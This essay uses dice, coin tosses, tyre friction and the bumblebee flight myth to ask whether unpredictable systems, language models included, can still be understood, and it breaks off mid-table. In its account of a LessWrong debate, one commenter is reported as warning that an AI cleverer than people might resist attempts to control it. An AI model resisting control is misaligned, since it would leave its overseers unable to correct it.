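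Strzalko, Grabski and colleagues (2011), in *How Chaotic (or Random) Is the Dice Throw?*, modelled a die as a uniform solid with sharp edges and sorted the possible throws by the face the die comes to rest on. A throw lies on the border between two faces if it leaves the die balanced on an edge. Around almost every other throw, they found a region of slightly different throws that all give the same face. Someone accurate enough to stay inside that region could repeat the result at will, but the region is usually tiny. Marcin Kapitaniak, then a doctoral student at the University of Aberdeen, said in *Predicting a die throw* (2012) that only a good magician could do it, and that a die is easier to predict when it lands on something soft.

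### A prediction about wobbling coins

The mechanics is useful even if we can never use it to predict how a coin will land. In 2007 Diaconis, Susan Holmes and Richard Montgomery used it to predict something about coin tosses that people had not noticed in centuries.

Keller's coin turns exactly end over end, but a real thumb also makes the coin wobble. Imagine an arrow sticking straight out of the side that starts on top. During the flight, the arrow circles around an axis that stays fixed in the room, always at the same angle to it, ψ. When ψ is 90 degrees, the arrow points upwards for exactly half of each circle. At smaller angles, the circle leans towards the arrow's starting position and the arrow points upwards for longer, so the coin is more likely to land the way it started. Bayesian Spectacles' *Why a Flipped Coin Favors the Side It Started On* (2026) gives the formula for a vigorous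 toss that someone catches in the hand:

p = 1/2 + (1/π)·arcsin(cot²ψ), for ψ between 45 and 135 degrees.

An angle of 80 degrees gives a probability of 0.51 that the coin lands with the same side up as it started, and 60 degrees gives 0.61. At 45 degrees the probability reaches 1, because the coin wobbles like a frisbee and never turns over. From high-speed film of 27 flips, Diaconis, Holmes and Montgomery estimated that the probability is about 0.51 for ordinary people's tosses. The bias favours whichever side starts facing up, whether heads or tails.

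Such a small bias is hard to detect by counting. Su estimates in *Are Coins Fair?* that it takes about 250,000 flips to tell 51% from 50%. That figure is cautious, because the standard deviation, the usual measure of how far chance moves a result, is already down to half a percentage point after 10,000 flips. But a one-point bias is then only two standard deviations, which a sceptic could attribute to luck.

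In *Fair coins tend to land on the same side they started* (2023), Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues report that 48 people flipped 44 kinds of coin 350,757 times. The coins landed on the side they started on 178,079 times, or 50.8%, which is about 2,700 more than half, a difference of nine standard deviations. Heads came up 50.0% of the time.

The share of flips that landed on the starting side varied between people, from 48.7% to 60.1%, which makes sense if some of them wobble the coin more than others. The bias shrank as they practised, and Bartoš and colleagues think about 10,000 flips might be enough to nearly remove it. Practice may have reduced the wobble, or the flippers may just have been tired. They knew what the experiment was testing, so some could in principle have nudged the results. The researchers checked video recordings and found nothing suspicious, and when they left out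 the four people with the largest bias, the same-side share was still 50.6%.

Physicists and statisticians could not have predicted the result of any one of these tosses, but they correctly predicted a bias of about one percentage point across all of them. They worked it out from the mechanics of tossing and a few measurements of tosses made by hand.

### Where one in six comes from

People who play with dice rarely need mechanics. *Asymmetric dice are unfair* (hapax, 2020) explains why. If we rub the numbers off a well-made die, we can't tell its faces apart, so we have no reason to expect one more than another. The six chances are therefore equal, and since they add up to 1, each is 1/6.

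This is enough to say a lot about a long series of throws. In 600 throws, we should expect 600 × 1/6 = 100 sixes. The standard deviation is

√(600 × 1/6 × 5/6) ≈ 9.1,

so about 95% of such series will contain between 82 and 118 sixes. If a die gives 150, that is more than five standard deviations too many, and we should suspect the die.

Real dice can fail this test. In 1894 the biologist Raphael Weldon reported the results of rolling 12 dice 26,306 times. According to *Windows of predictability in dice motion* (Dimitriadis, 2013), fives and sixes made up 33.77% of the results, when a fair die would give 33.33%. Over 315,672 results, that difference comes to about 1,400 extra fives and sixes, again more than five standard deviations. A likely cause is that drilling out the spots leaves the five and six faces lightest. Makers of casino dice fill the holes with paint of the same density as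 the die. When a researcher named Labby repeated the experiment in 2009 with an automatic roller, the results were close to fair.

Even a perfect die can favour one face, depending on how it is thrown. In simulations by Strzalko and colleagues, the face that starts at the bottom is more likely than any other to end up there. Inside Science describes the same effect for the top face, reporting that dice thrown with the 1 on top are slightly more likely to show a 1. The chances become equal only with a very fast spin and many bounces, which nobody can produce by hand. Players can fix this by picking the starting position at random. Each face then benefits from the throw equally often, so the chance of a six is exactly 1/6.

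Keller proved that when a coin turns end over end, the chance of heads approaches 1/2 as tosses get more vigorous, even if the coin always starts heads up. On a graph of speed against spin, the stripes that give heads and tails become so narrow that any smooth spread of speeds and spins covers about equal areas of both. *Predicting the outcome of roulette* (2012) recounts that Henri Poincaré had already made this argument about a spinning wheel with alternating red and black sections. Tiny differences in the push decide the colour, so red and black are equally likely.

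Without symmetry, guessing the chances is much riskier. Mahadevan and Yong (2011), in *Probability, physics, and the coin toss*, asked how thick a coin must be to land on its edge one time in three. The mathematician John von Neumann reportedly answered on the spot that the thickness should be 0.354 of the diameter. He presumably assumed that the coin was equally likely to point in any direction, and his geometry was correct under that assumption. But the answer depends on how the coin moves. A coin that turns end over end can point only in the directions on a single circle, so its thickness should be 1/√3, or about 0.577, of its diameter. Mahadevan and Yong confirmed this with real thick coins.

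### Unpredictable systems that people understand

Someone who cannot predict how a die will land may still know the laws that govern the throw, the chance of each face, how much the count for each face is likely to vary in 600 throws, and why a soft table makes prediction easier. So being unable to predict single outcomes does not show that someone doesn't understand the process.

Predicting a particular dice throw from Newton's laws would require simulating it impact by impact, but nobody concludes from this that we don't understand dice. This weakens a common argument that neural networks are a mystery. *AI and World Models* reasons that the only way to predict what a large network will do is to run it. The paper adds that many networks do not give reproducible outputs because they use random seeds. But a seed is the number that starts a random-number generator, and anyone who records it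 can get the same random numbers again. The claim that nobody understands these networks may still be true, but it needs better support.

Guest and colleagues use the double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from the end of another, to make the same point. Harvard's *Chaotic Pendulum* describes one that the university uses for demonstrations. Two equations govern its motion, and physicists do not think they are missing anything about how it works. The equations become simple when the swings are small, but after a large push the arms whirl chaotically, and two pushes that look identical soon lead to different motions.

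The blogger kripken, whose fields are neuroscience and computer science, accepts this about the double pendulum and agrees that we can understand a system without predicting everything about it. But he objects that a double pendulum has only two arms, and that knowing how one particle moves did not give physicists statistical mechanics, the theory of how very large numbers of particles behave together.

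The simplest case shows what that theory added. Take one molecule of mass m that bounces back and forth at speed v between two walls a distance L apart. It hits each wall once every 2L/v seconds, and every hit changes its momentum by 2mv. Its average push on a wall is therefore

2mv ÷ (2L/v) = mv²/L.

Gas molecules hit the walls of their container so often that the hits add up to a steady pressure, which depends on the average of v² over all the molecules. This average also determines the temperature. Pressure and temperature do not appear in the laws of collision, so physicists had to work out that these averages were the right quantities to study. They could then predict how a gas behaves without following individual molecules.

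The success of statistical mechanics gives little reason to hope for a similar theory of what a particular network does. Molecules of the same gas are interchangeable, so swapping any two doesn't change the pressure. If we shuffled the weights of a trained network, it would stop working. We may learn something about networks in general from averages over the weights, but those averages leave out the arrangement that makes one network good at chess and another good at French.

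### How a language model picks the next word

Language models contain something very like a die. The probabilities for the next word start out as scores, one for each candidate. The program turns the scores into probabilities by raising the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing by the total. Suppose that the text so far is "The bee landed on the" and that there are only three candidates:

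| Next word | Score | e to the power of the score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| flower | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 |
| leaf | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 |
| table | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 |

The program then draws a random number between 0 and 1. It writes "flower" if the number is at most 0.67, "leaf" if it is between 0.67 and 0.91, and "table" if it is higher.

We understand this draw as well as we understand a die. In 600 draws from the same scores, we should expect about 400 flowers, with a standard deviation of about 12. Because of this random draw, a chatbot can give two different answers to the same question, and nobody can say in advance which one will appear.

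Developers can also change how much chance is involved. They often divide the scores by a number called the temperature before working out the probabilities. A temperature of 0.5 turns the scores 2, 1 and 0 into 4, 2 and 0, and raises the probability of "flower" to 0.87. Developers can remove the random draw by setting the program to always take the word with the highest score. The model would then write "flower" every time, but we would still not know why "flower" scored 2 and "table" scored 0.

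The scores come from the learned computation, so the comparison with dice fails here. A die's symmetry gives us the probabilities before anyone throws it. If the three words were interchangeable like the faces of a die, each would have a probability of 1/3. A network with random weights does usually spread its probabilities fairly evenly, but training makes them uneven. Anyone with access to the trained network can read off the exact probabilities, which no dice player can do, but this does not explain them. In 2023 researchers at Anthropic, quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), wrote that they understood the mathematics of a trained network exactly, but not why those operations lead to the behaviour they see.

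Collecting more outputs may not help, as the two XOR networks showed, so researchers have to experiment on a network's insides. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) argues that they can work out in advance how much experimenting they will need, and that they will need more the closer the nearest rival explanation is to the true one. Similarly, it takes far more flips to tell a coin that lands heads 51% of the time from a fair coin than to tell one that lands heads 60% of the time from a fair coin.

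A weighted die is more like a language model than a fair die is, because its probabilities can't be worked out from symmetry and have to be measured. *Energy Dissipation Modulates Sensitivity to Corner Advantage in Weighted Dice* (2026) describes experiments on dice with extra weight in the corners. As the mass increased, the advantage of a loaded corner had less influence on the results. The dice may have lost energy differently when they hit the surface, or the extra mass may have mattered in some other way, and the experiments could not fully separate the two explanations. The paper suggests changing the surface, the friction or the slope of the ramp while leaving the weights where they are. A die has only six probabilities to explain, while a language model produces tens of thousands of new scores for every word it writes.

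## Tyres: reliable engineering from fitted curves

Engineers have to measure a tyre's grip, much as a gambler has to measure the chances of a weighted die. They fit a curve to the measurements and use it to design brakes and predict how cars will handle. Physicists have a theory of why rubber grips, but it came decades after the tyres and is still incomplete.

### How rubber holds the road

A tyre touches much less of the road than it seems to. Roads are rough at every scale, from stones a few millimetres across to bumps too small to see, and the tread rests on the tops of the bumps. In *Rubber Friction*, a review of the field, Persson and Xu (2025) estimate that the pressure at these points is about 10 megapascals. The average pressure under a tyre is only about 0.2 megapascals, so the rubber touches about 2% of the area it appears to cover.

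Part of a tyre's grip comes from the rubber deforming. As the tread slides, each bump in the road squeezes the rubber, which then springs back. The rubber does not return all the energy, because its long molecules rub against one another and turn some of it into heat. It therefore pushes harder on the side of the bump where it is being squeezed than on the side where it is springing back, and the difference slows the tyre.

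The amount of energy lost depends on how quickly the squeezing happens. Rubber that slides at 1 metre per second over bumps 1 millimetre apart goes through 1,000 squeezes a second. If the bumps are a thousandth of a millimetre apart, it goes through a million. Slowly squeezed rubber is soft and returns nearly all the energy. Very rapidly squeezed rubber behaves like glass, about 1,000 times stiffer, and again loses little. The losses are greatest in between. Persson and Xu derive a rough formula for this part of the friction coefficient, which is the friction force divided by the load on the tyre:

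friction coefficient ≈ (π/4) × (slope of the bumps) × (loss ratio).

The loss ratio runs from 0, for rubber that returns all the energy, to 1. With a typical slope of 1 (45 degrees), the formula gives at most about 0.8. A loss ratio of 0.2 gives 0.16.

The rest of the grip comes from adhesion. Tiny patches of rubber molecules stick to the road, stretch as the tyre moves on, and let go, and the energy stored by stretching turns into heat. Adhesion is strongest at an intermediate speed, typically about 1 centimetre per second at room temperature, because random molecular motion breaks the bonds before they have stretched far at very low speeds, and the molecules have no time to bond at very high speeds.

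K. A. Grosch separated the two effects in experiments published in 1963. He dragged rubber at many temperatures over surfaces that included glass and abrasive paper, slowly enough not to heat it. The curves of friction against speed at different temperatures were pieces of a single curve, shifted along the speed axis. Cooling the rubber had the same effect as sliding it faster, and the size of the shift matched the one that relates temperature to the rubber's stiffness, which can be measured without sliding anything. This was good evidence that friction comes from the way the rubber deforms. On smooth glass, the friction curve had one peak, from adhesion. Rough abrasive gave another peak at higher speeds, from deformation, and when Grosch dusted the abrasive with powder to stop the rubber from sticking, the adhesive part of the friction disappeared.

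The shift can be large. A standard formula for it, which Persson and Xu give, is

log₁₀ a = −17.44·(T − T₀) / (T − T₀ + 51.6),

where T₀ is the temperature at which the rubber turns glassy. For ordinary car tyres it is about −40°C. The formula gives −9.38 at 20°C and −7.62 at 0°C, a difference of 1.76 powers of ten. Cooling a tyre from 20°C to 0°C is therefore like making it slide nearly 60 times faster, although for most rubbers the formula is accurate only over a limited range of temperatures.

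In 2001 the physicist Bo Persson published a theory that predicts friction from measurements of the road's roughness at each scale and of the rubber's stiffness and energy loss at each rate of squeezing. The theory gives the true area of contact and the energy lost to bumps of every size. None of the measurements involves friction, so experimenters can test the theory by measuring friction afterwards. Persson and Xu report good agreement for steady sliding, once the calculation includes heating and the softening of rubber under large strains. Persson is reviewing his own theory, but he openly acknowledges its gaps.

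One gap is that the theory does not give the strength of the adhesion. For this, Persson and Xu use a fitted curve:

adhesive stress = s · exp(−0.17·[log₁₀(v/v*)]²).

Here v is the sliding speed, v* is about 1 centimetre per second, and s, the peak stress, is between 4 and 8 megapascals for car tyres. At 1 metre per second, v/v* is 100 and its logarithm is 2, so the stress is exp(−0.68), or about half the peak. A separate theory of how molecules bond and detach predicts a peak of this kind, but in the theory's simplest form the peak covers about two powers of ten in speed, whereas experiments show about four.

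### What physicists still don't know about rubber

Persson and Xu's main open problem is which bumps to count. On a typical road, each tenfold range of bump sizes contributes about the same amount of friction from deformation. Counting bumps from a millimetre down to a thousandth of a millimetre covers three such ranges, and counting down to a millionth of a millimetre covers six. If the roughness continued in the same way, including the smaller bumps would double the calculated friction from deformation.

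Persson and Xu leave out bumps smaller than about a thousandth of a millimetre, where the typical slope reaches 1, because this gives good agreement with experiments. The theory also assumes gentle slopes, so including smaller bumps would not be justified. But nobody has established why the smaller bumps should not matter. Wax that seeps out of the rubber may cover them, or the road may damage the surface of the rubber. *On the nature of surface roughness with application to contact mechanics*, a 2005 paper by Persson and colleagues, proposed that a "dead" layer a few thousandths of a millimetre thick contributes very little friction.

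The 2005 paper also described deformation as the main source of a tyre's grip. In *Tire tread block dynamics*, Miyashita and Persson (2026) say that deformation and adhesion are about equally important on clean roads. Physicists' explanation of how tyres grip changed in two decades, but this made no difference to drivers.

Heat causes further difficulties because the points of contact heat up within about a thousandth of a second, too briefly to warm the whole tyre, and this changes their friction. Miyashita, of the Yokohama Rubber Company, and Persson simulated a block of racing rubber half a centimetre tall. They moved its top slowly for 5 milliseconds and then at 2 metres per second. At first the bottom stuck to the road while the block stretched. When the bottom began to slide, it had the high friction of cold rubber, and the friction dropped to the lower value for hot rubber only after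 about a millimetre of sliding. Friction therefore depends on the rubber's recent motion as well as its present speed. A complete theory would also have to include the hot tracks that tiny bumps leave in the path of later bumps, which Persson and Xu say nobody has yet managed.

Pilots report that an icy runway is much more slippery with loose snow on it. Persson and Xu write that the reason is unclear, since ice sliding on ice usually has fairly high friction unless the ice is close to melting or sliding fast.

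### The Magic Formula

An engineer who designs brakes can ignore nearly all of this. In the 1980s Hans Pacejka, of Delft University of Technology, and colleagues developed a formula for the force between a tyre and the road. It became known as the Magic Formula, because it matches measurements very well although nobody derived it from the physics of rubber:

F = D sin(C arctan(Bx − E(Bx − arctan Bx))).

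For braking, x is the slip, the fraction by which the tread moves more slowly than the car. Slip is 0 for a freely rolling wheel and 1 for a locked wheel. The constant D is the greatest force the tyre can produce. B affects how steeply the force rises at first, C affects how far it falls after the peak, and E affects how sharply the curve bends.

Suppose that B = 10, C = 1.9, E = 0.97 and D = 4,000 newtons, which is reasonable for a dry road and a tyre carrying a quarter of the weight of a 1,630-kilogram car. At a slip of 0.1, Bx is 1 and arctan Bx is 0.785. The expression in the outer brackets is

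1 − 0.97·(1 − 0.785) = 0.792.

Its arctangent is 0.670. Multiplying by C gives 1.273, whose sine is 0.956, so the force is about 3,820 newtons. The same steps give the other values:

| Slip | Braking force |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 750 N |
| 0.1 | 3,820 N |
| 0.18 | 4,000 N |
| 1 (locked wheel) | 3,660 N |

Engineers can put these forces into Newton's laws. If all four tyres brake at a slip of 0.1, the car stops from 100 kilometres per hour in about 41 metres. With locked wheels it needs about 43 metres, and it can't steer. This is why anti-lock brakes are designed to keep the slip near the peak of the curve. Engineers need to know where the peak is to design them, but not which bumps in the road produce it.

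To find the constants, testers press a tyre against a moving belt or drum, set the slip, measure the force and repeat. A computer then finds the constants that bring the curve closest to the measurements. These constants describe one tyre under one load, on one surface and within one temperature range. A commonly used set for ice is B = 4, C = 2 and E = 1, with D at a tenth of the load. With these values, the formula gives a force of about 270 newtons at a slip of 0.1, and a stopping distance of nearly 600 metres. Nobody could have worked out these results from the constants for a dry road. Later versions of the formula allow for changes in load and in the angle of the wheel, but they have dozens of constants, and finding them takes many more tests.

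The fit can also fail when the slip changes quickly. In Miyashita and Persson's simulation, the same sliding speed could give two different friction forces, depending on how far the rubber had already slid. No curve based only on the present speed can give both. They found a simple replacement, which starts with the friction of cold rubber and changes over to that of hot rubber as the block slides:

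friction = cold·e^(−5d) + hot·(1 − e^(−5d)),

where d is the sliding distance in millimetres. After 0.2 millimetres the cold value still has a weight of 37%, and after a full millimetre less than 1%. The 5 is itself a fitted constant. Miyashita and Persson chose it to match their own full calculation, because the short formula gives nearly the same result with much less work.

### A fitted curve for language models

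Companies that train language models also depend on a fitted curve, called a scaling law. It relates a network's prediction error to its number of weights and the amount of training text.

Researchers measure the error with a quantity called loss. For each word, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the word that came next. If the network gave "flower" a probability of 0.67 and the next word was "flower", the loss is 0.40. If the next word was "table", with a probability of 0.09, the loss is 2.41. Training reduces the average loss over a huge amount of text.

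In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes and fitted this formula to their losses:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28.

N is the number of weights, and D now means the number of words or word-pieces in the training text. For 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion words or word-pieces, the formula gives

L = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94.

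Doubling the text would lower the loss by about 0.029, and doubling it again by about 0.024. The 1.69 is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and text, because nobody can predict every word that people write.

The formula was very useful, because a company could estimate the loss of an expensive network before training it. But in 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI recovered much of the data from a graph in Hoffmann's paper and found that the published constants fitted it poorly. Their own constants were

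L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366.

For the same network, this formula gives a loss of about 1.97, less than 2% above the earlier figure. But the two formulas lead to opposite advice. The cost of training is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the amount of text, so a company could train a network half the size on twice the text for about the same money. That network would have a lower loss than the original according to the first formula, but a higher loss according to the second. The formulas also give different values for the lowest possible loss, 1.69 and 1.82, and no experiment has come near enough to these values to settle the question.

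The constants also depend on the kind of text, as a tyre's constants depend on the road. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small networks using each combination of the public datasets and training methods from 2019 to 2025. They found that better data had reduced the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 12, and better network designs and training methods by a factor of 3.7. They compared the networks on question-and-answer tests because losses on a fixed text do not fairly compare networks that learned from different data.

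### The sudden fall in loss in 2026

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues that AI companies should use loss to compare models and to agree on safety standards. (Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average loss.) He describes training a network to predict text as "a much simpler and less interpretable process" than the targeted techniques people might imagine. He trusts the measurement but does not claim to understand the networks.

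The figures are for base models, which have been trained to predict text but have not had the later training that makes a chatbot. OpenAI tested 13 of them on the same sample of its own computer code, which it had kept out of their training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the results for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They fitted two straight lines, which show the loss falling by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

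Extending the first line from February to November 2026 gives a fall of less than 0.02, while the second line gives nearly 0.12. Scaling laws relate loss to the number of weights and the amount of text, not to dates, so this difference does not mean that they failed. A graph of braking force against test date would also jump if the driver began pressing the pedal harder.

Something like this may have happened at OpenAI. In *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) objects that METR's analysis should have considered a fairly ordinary explanation. gw suggests that OpenAI struggled for two years to train larger base models, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, in a model that appeared at about the time of the break. This fits the dates, but nobody can test it properly unless OpenAI publishes the number of weights and the amount of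 training text for each model.

Part of the change may also come from the measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspected the shape of the graph was an artefact, and that OpenAI acknowledged the test sample was small. The blog's author doubts that this explains the break. He adds that between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it divides text into pieces, which can change the loss even if the network predicts no better.

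### From loss to abilities

A tyre formula gives the force on the car, which is what its users care about. People who use a chatbot want to know whether it can add up a bill or find the error in a contract, and hardly any of them care about its average loss. Engineers can use Newton's laws to calculate a car's stopping distance from the braking force, but there is no known equation for predicting a chatbot's abilities from its loss.

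Suppose a network is reading a text of 1,000 words, one of which is the answer to a sum. At first the network gives the answer a probability of 0.01, for a loss of 4.61. After more training it gives 0.99, for a loss of 0.01. The network now gets the sum right, but its average loss over the text has fallen by only 0.0046. Another network could achieve the same fall by making all 1,000 words about half a per cent more probable, and still fail at the sum. Someone who saw only the two averages could not tell which network had learned to add.

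The connection between loss and capability can be weak. According to OpenAI's figures, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have similar losses, but GPT-5.2 is far more capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with the reasoning model o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 149 on a measure of capability, against 127 for GPT-4o. Much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards good answers and is not included in a base model's loss. Jared Kaplan, who led influential early work on scaling laws and is now chief science officer at Anthropic, makes the same point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), where he calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after the first stage of training.

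In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure how much of models' improvement the loss doesn't capture. He compared open-weight reasoning models whose base models have the same loss. Newer models still scored higher on an index of many tests, though scores rose only about half as fast as those of the best public models of any loss. He is unsure whether this also holds for the leading companies' private models.

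We cannot tell from even a large fall in loss which abilities will come with it. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026), a short summary of Pachocki's figures, gives losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the correct next piece of code rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the model that could do new mathematics.

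In a remark reprinted in Don't Worry About the Vase, Eliezer Yudkowsky said that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki expects more "transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but does not say which ones.

### Weather, rocket exhaust and plant breeding

A 2023 exchange on LessWrong about whether such gaps matter began with Thane Ruthenis's post *Most People Don't Realize We Have No Idea How Our AIs Work*. Ruthenis thought the public still imagined AI as ordinary software, in which a person had written and understood every function, and that people would worry more if they knew otherwise. Ruthenis compared studying a network to watching a computer process encrypted data without having the key.

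Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied by separating engineered things whose odd behaviour engineers can usually explain in a straightforward way, such as planes, bridges and the Linux operating system, from those where they can't, such as plant varieties, most drugs and trained networks. He thought it would be at least slightly misleading to say "we have no idea" how crops and medicines work, and therefore also to say it about networks.

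This division is useful. General anaesthetics are a good example of the second group, since surgeons have used them since the 1840s but researchers still argue about how they cause unconsciousness. Tyres fall between the groups. An engineer can explain that a car slid on a cold morning because the rubber was too stiff, but not why a calculation of a tyre's grip should ignore the smallest bumps in the road.

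Another user, 1a3orn, made a broader objection, arguing that people who say nobody understands a network usually want a tangle of causes reduced to a few named steps that a person can reason about. Nobody can do this for the weather, rocket exhaust, the immune system or another person's brain either, and 1a3orn is still comfortable flying in a plane. Engineers can't redirect a rocket's exhaust after ignition, but they can redesign the rocket. Similarly, developers may be unable to edit a finished network predictably, but they can change its training with fairly predictable results.

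1a3orn supported this with predictions. Every language model good at chess will have had plenty of chess in its training data. The first models good at carrying out tasks on their own will have trained on data of that kind, and will be best at the tasks with the most high-quality data. It will be possible to make such a model that does badly on tests of textbook knowledge. The last prediction, which has held so far, is that developers will still mostly use training to give models new behaviour, even if methods for looking inside networks become 20 times better.

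1a3orn is right that people can predict and control a thing without knowing every step inside it. But rocket engineers know which totals matter and have laws that connect them, an advantage that network builders lack. A rocket's thrust is roughly the mass of exhaust that leaves each second multiplied by the exhaust's speed. An engine that expels 100 kilograms a second at 3,000 metres per second produces about 300,000 newtons, so engineers can ignore the swirls in the exhaust. Weather forecasters similarly work with pressure, temperature and humidity, and can often say afterwards why it rained. For a language model, the best-known total is the loss, which does not determine what the model can do.

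1a3orn's predictions are also fairly coarse. If a model has trained on a million games of chess, we can expect it to play chess, but we can't predict which positions it will misjudge. A tyre engineer with knowledge this coarse could say that rubber grips better than steel, but could not design an anti-lock brake.

Ruthenis replied to Byrnes that things in the second group are not all equally safe. If networks belong with drugs and crops, people should worry about them more than about ordinary software, but that does not show that networks are as safe as crops. Another commenter pointed out that a drug can't hurt people who don't take it, and that a new wheat won't resist attempts to control it, whereas an AI cleverer than people might.

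Ruthenis replied to 1a3orn that people accept a technology for several reasons at once, and that many accept AI partly because they think it is "just software". They would not be reassured, Ruthenis argued, to hear that it is as uncontrollable as the weather and as hard to understand as a human brain. This may be true, but it is a point about public opinion. Another participant suggested that the two disagreed more about messaging than about facts. Nobody had disputed that AI is about as unpredictable as the weather, this participant said, but it was "quite a stretch" to summarise that as having no idea how it works.

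They did disagree about what to study. 1a3orn thought safety researchers were neglecting how networks generalise from their training data, and guessed that ten times as many studied the insides of finished networks. Someone else replied that the two kinds of research help each other. To understand a car, they said, people should drive it and measure its acceleration and turning circle, but also open the bonnet.

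### Whether reliable use shows understanding

John Dunlop patented his pneumatic tyre in 1888, 75 years before Grosch published his experiments. Drivers relied on tyres throughout that time, and would have done so whether or not physicists understood rubber. Reliable use is therefore poor evidence that anyone understands the mechanism. It strongly suggests that people have tested the thing in conditions like those in which they use it, and such testing is enough for many purposes.

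People sometimes use fitted curves even when they have a theory, so using one does not show that they lack understanding. Tyre engineers kept the Magic Formula after Persson published his theory because it is quick, and accurate in the conditions they have measured. Miyashita and Persson fitted a short formula to their own detailed calculation. Scaling laws therefore do not prove that networks are a mystery, although no one has yet found a theory from which to derive the laws' constants.

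Correctly predicting what happens in conditions nobody has measured is much better evidence of understanding than doing so in conditions already measured. Racing rubber turns glassy at about −10°C, about 30 degrees higher than ordinary tyre rubber does, and grips best at around 100°C when it slides at about 1 metre per second. Someone who knows why temperature affects grip can predict, without a test, that a racing tyre will grip badly on a cold morning, whereas someone who has only a curve fitted on a hot track has no reason to expect this.

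Researchers have used small networks to predict the losses of much larger ones, so scaling laws have passed a test of this kind for loss, but they have not passed one for particular abilities. Engineers also know from the theory of rubber which changes can make an old measurement useless, such as cold, water or a different road surface. Developers have no comparable list for a language model. In 2024, for example, someone testing whether a chatbot could compare 9.11 with 9.9 would have had little reason to check whether associations with Bible verses were affecting its answer.

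## Bumblebee flight: a wrong model mistaken for a mystery

In the usual version of the bumblebee story, scientists have proved that bumblebees cannot fly, but the bees don't know this and fly anyway. The calculation in the story came from established physics but did not match the bee, whereas the Magic Formula fits tyres without a theory behind it.

### A book in Paris and a dinner in Germany

The best-documented source is a French book on insect flight, *La locomotion chez les animaux* (1934), by the zoologist and aeronautical engineer Antoine Magnan. In the introduction, Magnan wrote that he had applied the laws of air resistance to insects and had concluded, with the mathematician André Sainte-Laguë, that "their flight is impossible".

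Magnan did not believe the conclusion. He wrote that insects plainly do fly, and that the calculation's disagreement with reality should surprise nobody because the aerodynamic properties of an insect's wing were still unknown. The wing has a stiff front edge, a thin flexible back edge and a grooved surface, and Magnan's own experiments had not settled what the grooves do. The passage concerns insects in general, not bumblebees, and gives no figures for the calculation. Michael Dickinson, a biologist who studies insect flight, presumes that Sainte-Laguë compared a bee's weight with the most lift an aircraft wing of that size could produce at that speed.

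The rival story has no document behind it. John McMasters, an aerodynamics engineer at Boeing, tried to find the person who started it. According to the Geophysical Institute's *Bumbling Bees and Fast Flies*, he found that the story was circulating in German technical universities in the early 1930s. The closest he got to its origin was an anecdote in which a biologist at a dinner asked a Swiss aerodynamicist how bees fly. The aerodynamicist assumed that the wings were smooth flat plates and quickly calculated that they could not hold a bee up. He later looked at a wing under a microscope and saw his mistake, but by then the biologist's version had spread.

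McMasters did not name the man in his dinner story. Snopes' *Bumblebees Can't Fly* (2013) reports that some accounts blame students of the German physicist Ludwig Prandtl and others blame Jakob Ackeret, who, unlike Prandtl, was Swiss. IFLScience's *The Strange Myth That Bees Shouldn't Be Able to Fly* suggests that the dinner is probably a garbled version of Magnan's remark. That may be right, but if McMasters' dates are correct, the story could be older than Magnan's book. Germans were discussing the subject by then. In 1919, Demoll and Hoff exchanged letters about insect and bird flight in a scientific journal, under the title *Der Flug der Insekten und der Vögel*. Their exchange makes the dinner conversation plausible but does not confirm that it took place.

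Nobody knows how the claim came to be about bumblebees. According to a 1968 book called *Insects*, quoted by Today in Science History, Magnan made "very careful studies of bumblebee flight" and decided that bumblebees cannot fly at all. Even Caltech, announcing research on honeybees in 2005, wrote that Magnan and his assistant had calculated that bee flight was impossible. Magnan did publish a wrong result, but he said in the same introduction that it was wrong.

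### The lift on a fixed wing

We can redo the calculation with real measurements. The lift on a wing in a steady stream of air is

L = ½ρv²SC,

where ρ is the density of the air, v the speed, S the area of the wings and C the lift coefficient, a number that depends mainly on the wing's shape and its tilt. To stay up, a bee needs lift equal to its weight.

Dudley and Ellington (1990), in *Mechanics of Forward Flight in Bumblebees I. Kinematics and Morphology*, measured a worker bumblebee of 175 milligrams, which weighs 1.72 millinewtons. Its wings had a total area of 1.06 square centimetres. If it held them out stiffly at 4 metres per second, in air with a density of 1.23 kilograms per cubic metre, it would need

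C = 2 × 0.00172 / (1.23 × 4² × 0.000106) ≈ 1.65.

The companion paper, *Mechanics of Forward Flight in Bumblebees II. Quasi-Steady Lift and Power Requirements*, gives lift coefficients for real wings. Dudley and Ellington cut the wings from freshly killed bees, fixed them to a pin in a wind tunnel and measured the force at many angles. The highest coefficient for a worker's wing was 0.77 at 2 metres per second and 0.64 at 5. Conventional aerofoils reach only about 0.85 at this scale. The table uses 0.8 at every speed, a generous figure because it is higher than both measured maximums.

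| Flight speed | Lift coefficient needed | Share of weight supported at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 26 | 3% |
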